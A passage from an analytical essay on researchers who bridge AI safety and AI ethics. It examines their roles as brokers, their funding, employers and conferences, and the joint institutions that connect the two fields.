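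Safety researchers mostly worry that cooperation would push catastrophic risk aside. Bristow and colleagues report the fear that working only on present harms would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Effective altruists have raised more detailed objections in online discussions. The commenters chose to take part, some of them anonymously, so their opinions can't establish what safety researchers in general think.

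In one such discussion, a contributor proposed that the two fields form a political coalition to slow research, reduce the excitement and bring in public scrutiny. He argued that the harm came from a few companies developing dangerous systems without proper oversight, whether those systems were stupid or superintelligent.

A sympathetic reader replied that coalitions tend to dilute their members' goals. For instance, both fields might agree that testing is important but disagree seriously about which tests to run. The reader also worried that safety researchers would stop saying things their allies found strange, and so reason less openly. Others answered that nobody was proposing a merger, so each field could still run its own tests, and that people with different beliefs also bring knowledge a group lacks.

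Another reader raised a deeper objection. If AI poses no risk of extinction, its expected harm is much smaller, and its benefits may outweigh that harm. People who disagree about that risk can therefore blame the same company and still want very different restrictions on it. The contributor replied that he was addressing readers who already thought the risks were too high, for whatever reason. That is a fair answer if the aim is to get some regulation, but it won't keep a coalition together once the regulation exists and one side thinks it is enough.

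### Ally or opponent

Seth Lazar's case shows how hard it can be for one side to classify someone who works in both fields. In another online discussion, about hostile press coverage of effective altruism, one participant thought Lazar would always oppose the movement. A second grouped him with philosophers who compete with it for funding and attention, as distinct from harsher critics such as Gebru. The first doubted this distinction and thought Lazar's views were not very far from Gebru's. A third said that Jess Whittlestone, co-author of the paper on the four dimensions, had found it productive to talk with Lazar.

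The participants were mainly judging Lazar's attitude to effective altruism, which is a poor guide to his relations with AI safety. A person can reject the movement and still work with safety researchers, as Lazar did when he co-organized the Stanford workshop. One member of the community considered Lazar beyond persuasion, but another, who proposed the coalition, named conversations with Lazar and Maas as an inspiration for his essay.

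Theories of brokerage predict this suspicion of divided loyalty, although we can learn little about Lazar's reputation among researchers from a few comments. One participant pointed out that the suspicion was mutual. He told ethics colleagues that they would never persuade the most committed safety people that work on justice was worth doing, and he recommended cooperating with everyone else.

### Two diagnoses of the quarrel

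Häggström wants the hostility to end, as do Bristow and colleagues, but they explain it differently. Häggström thinks the main question is whether existential risk is real, and he argues that it is. In his experience, ethics researchers who dismiss the danger rarely give good reasons, so he looks for psychological explanations. One is that a speaker who opens every talk with a joke about the Terminator may come to believe the subject is silly. Another is that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may struggle to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone.

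He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and he also criticizes his own side. He now thinks safety researchers should talk less about distant future generations and more about the danger to people alive today. But his essay ends by appealing for unity, partly to people whose reasoning it has just explained away. An ethics researcher who thinks she has good arguments is unlikely to find this inviting.

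Bristow and colleagues describe the two camps as stereotypes and list each side's grievances at similar length. Ethics researchers complain of condescension, unequal resources and losing their jobs for raising problems. Safety researchers complain that their critics call them racists or cultists instead of answering them. Some of the friction comes from different conversational norms. Safety researchers have gone to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI, which may be normal in their own community but made their hosts feel interrogated.

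Like Häggström, Bristow and colleagues think the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably the main point of disagreement and drives many of the others. But they expect researchers to cooperate without settling it, which Häggström does not. Their approach is easier to combine with Stix and Maas's agreements on policy, whereas Häggström's gives more weight to persuading the sceptics first.

Bristow and colleagues withheld several references from their essay to protect individuals and keep attention off particular incidents, and they thanked their commenters without naming them because the topic was so sensitive. They may have been overcautious, but they evidently thought that being publicly linked to an argument for reconciliation could cause somebody trouble.

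### Citations without answers

Much of the early response came from others who wanted to close the gap. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Baum and also Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Stix and Maas cite all of them and thank Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments on a draft. Some overlap is natural among papers on a narrow subject, but it can make interest look wider than it is.

The proposals received some welcome from AI ethics. The AIES conference published Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarised it favourably and called the divide "artificial". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which produces that series, posted a summary of the agreement proposal in 2021, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) included a version of that summary. But Stix and Maas had written the summary themselves, so it shows that the institute was willing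 to give them space, not that it had accepted their argument.

Later mentions are mostly brief. Häggström cites Stix and Maas as an example of people who use the terms "near-term" and "long-term", and Bristow and colleagues include them in a string of references to calls for common ground. Neither discusses whether an incompletely theorized agreement would work. Weidinger and colleagues cite *AI safety on whose terms* as one of several sources for a gap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists Raji and Dobbe's paper in its references. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which is about disagreement among people who label language data, describes the three-layer testing scheme in some detail. These examples suggest that researchers pick up a ready-made method more readily than a criticism, but there are too few to be sure.

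The most common response to these proposals therefore seems to have been polite neglect. They received more passing citations than arguments for or against them, and the harshest attacks were on effective altruism, AI safety as a whole or the idea of reconciliation. This fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that few papers in either field discuss the other in any depth. Most academic papers get no detailed reply, so the neglect isn't necessarily a penalty for trying to join the fields. A fairer test would be to count how many papers in each field cite each proposal, and compare those counts with those for specialist papers of the same year and type.

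Neglect may still discourage a researcher like Maya. She can answer a critic and perhaps win over some of the audience, but she can do little about colleagues who cite her paper and carry on as before. Dobbe was still making much the same case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his response to the International AI Safety Report, a major review of the evidence on advanced AI.

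## Careers and employers of researchers who work in both fields

Proposals to join AI safety and AI ethics have drawn little response, but that is a poor guide to their authors' careers, because colleagues can ignore a paper and still hire its author.

The five researchers in the table either publish in both literatures or have written a proposal to join the two. The facts about them come only from their public websites, CVs and papers, and from pages by their employers and funders. They were chosen over others who qualify, such as Hadfield-Menell, because their starting points differ widely. They are examples rather than a representative sample.

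| Researcher | Training | Where they publish | Posts | Sources of money | Advisory and conference roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Doctorates in philosophy and in mathematics (operations research) | FAccT, AIES, philosophy and science journals | Edinburgh; Carnegie Mellon; part-time at Google DeepMind | Employers; Schmidt Sciences | FAccT steering committee; programme co-chair of the joint safety and ethics conference; World Economic Forum council |
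| Seth Lazar | Doctorate in political theory | Philosophy journals, FAccT, AIES, machine-learning conferences | Australian National University; Johns Hopkins | Employers; Australian Research Council; several foundations; small company grants | Co-chaired AIES and FAccT; reviewed for the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Jess Whittlestone | Doctorate in behavioural science | AIES, policy papers | Cambridge; Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Employers | British officials; OECD expert network |
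| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Doctorate in genome evolution | Science journals, policy papers | Oxford; Cambridge | Employers; Survival and Flourishing Fund | OECD, United Nations, British ministers |
| Iason Gabriel | Doctorate in political philosophy | Philosophy journals, *Nature* | Oxford; Google DeepMind | Employers | Senior affiliate of Lazar's laboratory |

*Jess Whittlestone*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy institute, lists Whittlestone as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs* lists someone else as that centre's director of AI policy. Pages like these go out of date, so her current title is uncertain.

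### Which role each of them plays

Gould and Fernandez's five roles depend on which group a broker belongs to. Judging by where she publishes, Kasirzadeh belongs to AI ethics. Her website lists 22 published papers on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI and computing, ten of them from FAccT or AIES. The papers most plainly about safety appeared in journals in 2024 and 2025. She is mainly a representative, because she takes her own group's concerns to the other, as she did when she argued that ordinary social harms could add up to a catastrophe. But she also acted as a gatekeeper, who brings the other group's ideas into their own, when she helped run a tutorial on sociotechnical safety at FAccT in 2024.

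Lazar came to AI late, after about ten years of writing on the ethics of war and on moral decisions under risk. According to the CV published by his MINT Lab, he had been head of philosophy at the Australian National University before he published his first academic papers on AI. He then joined the ethics side, co-chairing AIES in 2021 and FAccT in 2022, and took its criticisms to safety researchers and governments, so he too is a representative. His role may be changing, because Johns Hopkins University describes his laboratory's work as "AI safety, governance, and resilience", which would suit many safety groups. If the description is accurate, he may come to belong to the safety field, which he used to address from outside.

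Whittlestone is a gatekeeper, someone who belonged to the policy circle that deals with extreme risks and used her place there to bring in other people's concerns. When TIME profiled her in 2023, she said she had mostly worked on extreme risks and was "almost worrying" that they now got too much attention compared with inequality, disinformation and concentrated power. She had encouraged British officials to consult ethics experts about that autumn's AI summit.

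Ó hÉigeartaigh has mostly been a coordinator, connecting members of his own group. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2011 to 2015. He also led the creation of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and, according to CSER, helped develop the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He now directs a programme shared by the two Cambridge centres. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's science and policy centre (CSaP), also describes projects with research leaders in China, but this is brokerage between countries. His 2019 article with Cave is the clearest link between his work and AI ethics.

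Iason Gabriel is an example of a researcher who works in both fields at a company. According to MINT Lab's *Iason Gabriel*, he is on Google DeepMind's ethics research team, and his subjects include value alignment and distributive justice. Value alignment is a central topic in AI safety, and distributive justice comes from political philosophy, which he taught at Oxford.

Another reader could reasonably assign at least Kasirzadeh or Lazar to a different role. None of the five is a liaison, someone who connects two fields without belonging to either. This is unsurprising, because liaisons seldom publish in either literature, so a selection based on publications will leave them out. They probably work for ministries, standards bodies and foundations.

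### A small circle

Several of these researchers have worked together, so they are less isolated than the word "broker" suggests. Kasirzadeh was a postdoctoral fellow in the Australian project on machine intelligence that Lazar led, according to the University of Edinburgh's page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. She has since written two papers with Gabriel. Gabriel is an affiliate of Lazar's laboratory, and in 2026 the two wrote a paper on AI alignment with nine others. Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked together at Cambridge and co-wrote a comment on the European Union's plans for regulating AI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

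Ties among a broker's contacts raise her constraint, but contacts who also work in both fields understand her work, can review it and will write her references. Krackhardt's broker, who is under pressure from two close-knit groups, has no such contacts. If Maya can count on five or six colleagues who also work in both fields, she can withstand more doubts from Wei's and Ines's friends.

A circle of researchers who work in both fields can eventually become a third group. Its members may keep citing and inviting one another while most people in safety and ethics continue working as before.

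### Honours from the two fields

Lazar and Kasirzadeh have held some of the most responsible positions in AI ethics. Lazar co-chaired both conferences and sat on FAccT's executive committee from 2022 to 2025. Kasirzadeh was programme co-chair of FAccT in 2023 and later joined its steering committee. People in these positions help decide who reviews papers and how the field presents itself, so colleagues are unlikely to appoint someone whose loyalty they seriously doubt.

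Lazar and Kasirzadeh both kept positions in AI ethics while working on safety. Lazar published *AI safety on whose terms* with Nelson and organized the first Stanford workshop in 2023, and he was still an area chair for FAccT in 2025. Kasirzadeh stayed on the steering committee while she was publishing on existential risk.

Neither case involves the most awkward way to work in both fields, which is for an ethics researcher to argue publicly that avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority. Colleagues might have been less welcoming to someone who did that. Lazar, by contrast, has often been a critic in the safety debate, and in 2023 he co-wrote an article called "Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?"

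AI safety has no conference to chair, so recognition there is harder to see. The nearest equivalents are invitations, affiliations and requests to judge other people's work. In 2025, Lazar spoke on a panel about mapping the arguments on existential risk at a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley. He also presented work at an alignment workshop in San Diego. In 2024 and 2025, he advised on AI safety grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh is an affiliate of GovAI (GovAI, *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*). Safety organizations evidently work with some researchers from AI ethics, including some who have questioned their priorities in print.

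Movement from safety into ethics is less visible. The biographies of Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh list no office at FAccT or AIES, although AIES published Whittlestone's paper on the four dimensions. Perhaps ethics researchers are slower to honour people who come from safety. Or these two may have preferred advising governments to running conferences, since both have advised governments a great deal.

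### Money from elsewhere

Chairing a conference is mostly unpaid, and the two fields have few salaried jobs of their own. Lazar's CV itemizes his grants, so it shows who funded his work once he was established in AI. The table gives the grants from 2022 to 2024 that the CV lists in US dollars.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $999,886 | How AI agents based on language models will affect society |
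| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $500,000 | A toolkit for sociotechnical AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing | $480,000 | Unrestricted support for sociotechnical AI safety |
| OpenAI | $50,000 | A "moral conscience" for AI agents, with Hadfield-Menell and others |
| AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme | $50,000 | Building up the normative philosophy of computing |
| Google | $10,000 | Social effects of language models |

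The first three grants make up about 95% of the nearly $2.1 million total. Two of them, worth $980,000, are explicitly for sociotechnical safety, so by 2024 some funders treated it as its own category. This would reduce the penalty Zuckerman describes for work that fits no category.

Before that, in 2021, the Australian Research Council had given Lazar a fellowship worth just over a million Australian dollars to study when it is legitimate to use AI to exercise power. He applied as a full professor, and one award doesn't contradict the finding that interdisciplinary proposals to the same council did worse on average.

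Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Cambridge centre on existential risk. *General support of AI*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records, lists $280,000 from Tallinn through the fund in 2024 for Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme. It also lists $170,000 in 2025 for the Responsible AI Lab of Angelina Wang, a fairness researcher at Cornell. The site lists more than 460 other grants by the fund, so these two show only that a donor concerned with extinction sometimes funds work closer to ethics.

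It is hard to say whether such a fund is a third party or part of the safety field. Its money comes from one donor, but it takes advice on individual grants from people like Lazar. A safety specialist might have judged Lazar's own application more harshly or more kindly than Tallinn would have. Either way, the result fits the prediction that large rewards come from funders who make their own choices.

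Kasirzadeh's fellowship is a simpler case of a third party rewarding a researcher. Schmidt Sciences' page *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her as an early career fellow under the heading "alignment". A foundation that uses the vocabulary of AI safety thus supports someone who became known through ethics conferences.

### Universities as a third audience

University departments are not clearly either peers or third parties. Three of the five researchers trained in philosophy or political theory and have worked in philosophy. The philosophers who hired them belong to neither AI safety nor AI ethics, and probably care little about the dispute between the two fields. They value a good article in a philosophy journal whichever side it helps.

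A philosopher has some of the independence that Simmel saw in a subordinate with resources of his own. If safety and ethics researchers both lost interest in Lazar, he could return to the ethics of war. A computer science student has no comparable alternative, because her department will probably ask specialists in her own subfield to assess her.

The more recent appointments also seem designed for people who work across fields. Kasirzadeh's post at Carnegie Mellon is shared between philosophy and a department that studies software and society, and Lazar joined a school of government and policy. These are good posts, but there can't be many of them. Lazar had also been a head of school well before he worked across the two AI fields, so his standing can't be a result of working in both. His case better fits the alternative explanation that people with secure positions can more safely take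 up risky work.

### One large employer

Companies have also given positions to researchers who work in both fields, though in these records the company is nearly always Google. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind. Kasirzadeh has been visiting faculty at Google Research and a visiting scientist at DeepMind, and later took a part-time research post there. Lazar spent a fifth of his time as a visiting researcher at Google for six months in 2025.

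The philosophers Henry Shevlin and Geoff Keeling have followed similar routes. Shevlin's CV lists a post at DeepMind from 2026, working on readiness for human-level AI and on human flourishing, alongside his post at Cambridge (Shevlin 2026). Keeling, a staff research scientist at Google, lists alignment and manipulation among his interests. His website, *Geoff Keeling*, lists an article in *Nature*, written with Gabriel and others, that calls for a new ethics for AI agents.

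Google DeepMind also publishes essays on AI and society through the DeepMind Institute. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that human-level AI may arrive as a society of many agents rather than a single mind, and that people will have to learn to govern it. The institute's other essays include pieces on keeping a model's reasoning transparent, which is a typical safety concern, and on spreading the benefits of AI around the world. This range is encouraging for researchers who want to combine the fields. But one of the first essay's three writers is a Google vice-president, and a series of essays is a much smaller commitment than a permanent research team.

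When one firm offers most of the company jobs for researchers who work in both fields, those researchers can't use competing offers to bargain. They also depend on that firm's continued interest in their work. Part-time and visiting posts reduce this risk because researchers keep their university salaries, but researchers in these posts have less say inside the company.

Working for a company can also damage a researcher's credibility. According to the *TIME* profile, many people in AI safety and governance work in industry, where they may have conflicts of interest, and Whittlestone hoped to take extreme risks seriously without such conflicts. She instead joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as one of its first two hires after the founding team (*CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*).

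### Teams that closed

Employers also close teams, so a list of hires makes job prospects look better than they are. Lazar and Nelson pointed out in 2023 that big AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team that year.

Employers have also closed safety groups. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked, in April 2024. Companies often move staff to other teams, so the work doesn't always end, but a researcher who had spent years explaining her value to one manager may have to start again with another.

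A government institute can stay open but stop supporting one of the two fields a bridging researcher works in. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This change would have removed much of the reason for employing someone to study both cyberattacks and discrimination, but would not have affected a technical researcher who worked only on cyberattacks.

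Whittlestone, by contrast, had advised officials that the government should pay more attention to inequality and other diffuse harms. Access to decision-makers is a reward for a broker, and several of the five have had plenty of it, but her experience suggests that access doesn't guarantee much influence over what governments study.

### The Stanford workshop

Researchers who work in both fields can also connect them through meetings and reports. Stanford's ethics centre, its institute for human-centred AI and Lazar's laboratory hosted the workshop on sociotechnical safety in 2023. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes the workshop.

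Ahmed spoke first, giving her account of the AI safety community, and later speakers soon turned to methods. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described how members of the public had gone online to help write rules for a language model. A model trained on those rules did modestly better on bias tests than one trained on rules written by researchers. Gabriel and Nahema Marchal of DeepMind had used focus groups from marginalized communities in the United States to write rules for how models should behave.

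Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI was more doubtful. Both projects involve people when a company adjusts a finished model, and he pointed out that nobody understands the effects of such adjustments very well. These adjustments may come too late to remove biases that the model picked up during its main training.

Other speakers presented ways to find risks. Shalaleh Rismani described a method from engineering that starts with the losses people want to avoid and works backwards to the hazards that could cause them. Tegan Maharaj proposed simulating possible futures to find dangers that analysts tend to underestimate, such as harms that pile up on the same groups. These talks were more practical than most of the bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found. Such papers may therefore understate what members of the two fields can teach one another when they meet.

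The speakers disagreed on some points. Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected that alignment research assumes a single set of human needs that an AI system can be aligned with. Mark Riedl suggested aligning systems with a community's norms instead, and the audience asked who would decide those norms and whether the norms would serve minorities. According to the summary, much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which might have been able to answer these questions.

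Of the 13 speakers named in the summary, five worked at companies or a non-profit laboratory, and the rest at universities or academic institutes. The organizers followed up with a workshop in Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and a retreat in Australia in 2025, both listed in Lazar's CV. Most workshops get less follow-up than this, but the series still depends on Lazar because he is so often an organizer.

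### A conference and an international report

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a more permanent attempt. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an international AI summit there. Kasirzadeh was the conference's programme co-chair in 2025 and 2026.

The 2026 conference accepted work that would be hard to place elsewhere. In a paper with Sydney Levine as lead author, Lazar and Gabriel propose that an AI system should act on the agreement that reasonable people would reach if they had time to negotiate. Since working that out every time would take too long, the system would use quicker rules of thumb when less is at stake. The idea comes from moral philosophy and the study of the mind, and its purpose is alignment. Lazar also presented a paper there criticizing tests of moral competence that give a model a tidy scenario and check its verdict,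 but not its reasons or whether it notices that it needs more information.

Both papers are good examples of interdisciplinary work on how a model should reason, but neither is evidence that the conference has brought together, say, people who audit welfare algorithms and people who study loss of control. Some attendees told Bo and colleagues that the opportunities for bridging were superficial.

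The most prominent joint work is the International AI Safety Report, which governments have sponsored and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Writers of the 2025 edition included Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the paper criticizing the 2016 safety agenda, and Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risk of extinction. That edition had sections on both bias and loss of control.

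Carina Prunkl, who had criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with Whittlestone, was one of two lead writers of the 2026 edition. This was a clear reward for a bridging researcher from an institution that answers to governments. But the new edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems, and bias no longer had its own section. As with Whittlestone and the British government, a bridging researcher held a prominent position while the agenda moved towards one of the two fields.

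### How an institution replaces its founders

A successful joint institution should make individual brokers less necessary. If Maya helps start a conference where Tomas meets Kofi and Ruth meets Lena, and each pair writes a paper, her betweenness falls from nine to one, even though she keeps all her coauthors.

An institution can also do things that a person can't. It can keep introducing people after its founder changes jobs. It can pay for reviewers from both fields, so nobody has to rely on Maya's word that a paper from the other field is sound. And a researcher who distrusts Maya may still go to a conference she helped start.

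Maya may keep her influence for a while by taking a post in the institution, such as programme chair. She would help decide which papers are accepted and who sits on which panel, which is arguably more power than she had as a go-between. But she would lose that power when somebody else takes over the post in a year or two. Obstfeld's distinction between a brief introduction and sustained joining applies here, since a chair remains useful only as long as people want help working together.

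None of this happens unless the institution mixes people from the two fields. If safety researchers at a joint conference attend only the safety sessions and ethics researchers only the ethics sessions, neither group will make new contacts in the other field. It will still take people like Maya to connect them, even though the conference's name suggests they are already connected.

### Careers that leave no public record

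These five careers are visible because they went well. CVs and staff pages are meant to make a good impression, so they list grants won and leave out grants refused. Lazar's CV lists 13 grants and, like nearly every academic's, no rejected applications. People who leave research usually disappear from staff pages. The students who described discouraging supervisors to Bo and colleagues did so anonymously, and people in that position have little reason to publish their accounts.

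A student can't judge the odds of success from five good careers without knowing how many people tried to bridge the fields. If ten tried, half succeeded, and the student might sensibly follow them, but if five hundred tried, 99% did less well or left no trace.

There is also no comparison group for judging whether working in both fields helped these researchers. For Lazar, it would be other philosophers who were heads of department in 2017 and stayed in one field. Demand for almost anyone who understood AI grew enormously in those years, so specialists in safety or in ethics may have gained just as much. Kasirzadeh has two doctorates and a talent for organizing conferences, so she would probably have done well in either field alone.

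A fairer study would start with people before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. It could reasonably begin with the attendance lists of the 2023 Stanford workshop and the 2024 FAccT tutorial, which presumably include students who never became well known. Researchers could match each student with specialists of the same age and training and find out where all of them work now. But the people who attended were already interested in the other field, and a supervisor had probably encouraged some of them, so even this study would miss people who gave up on working in both fields before telling anyone they were considering it.
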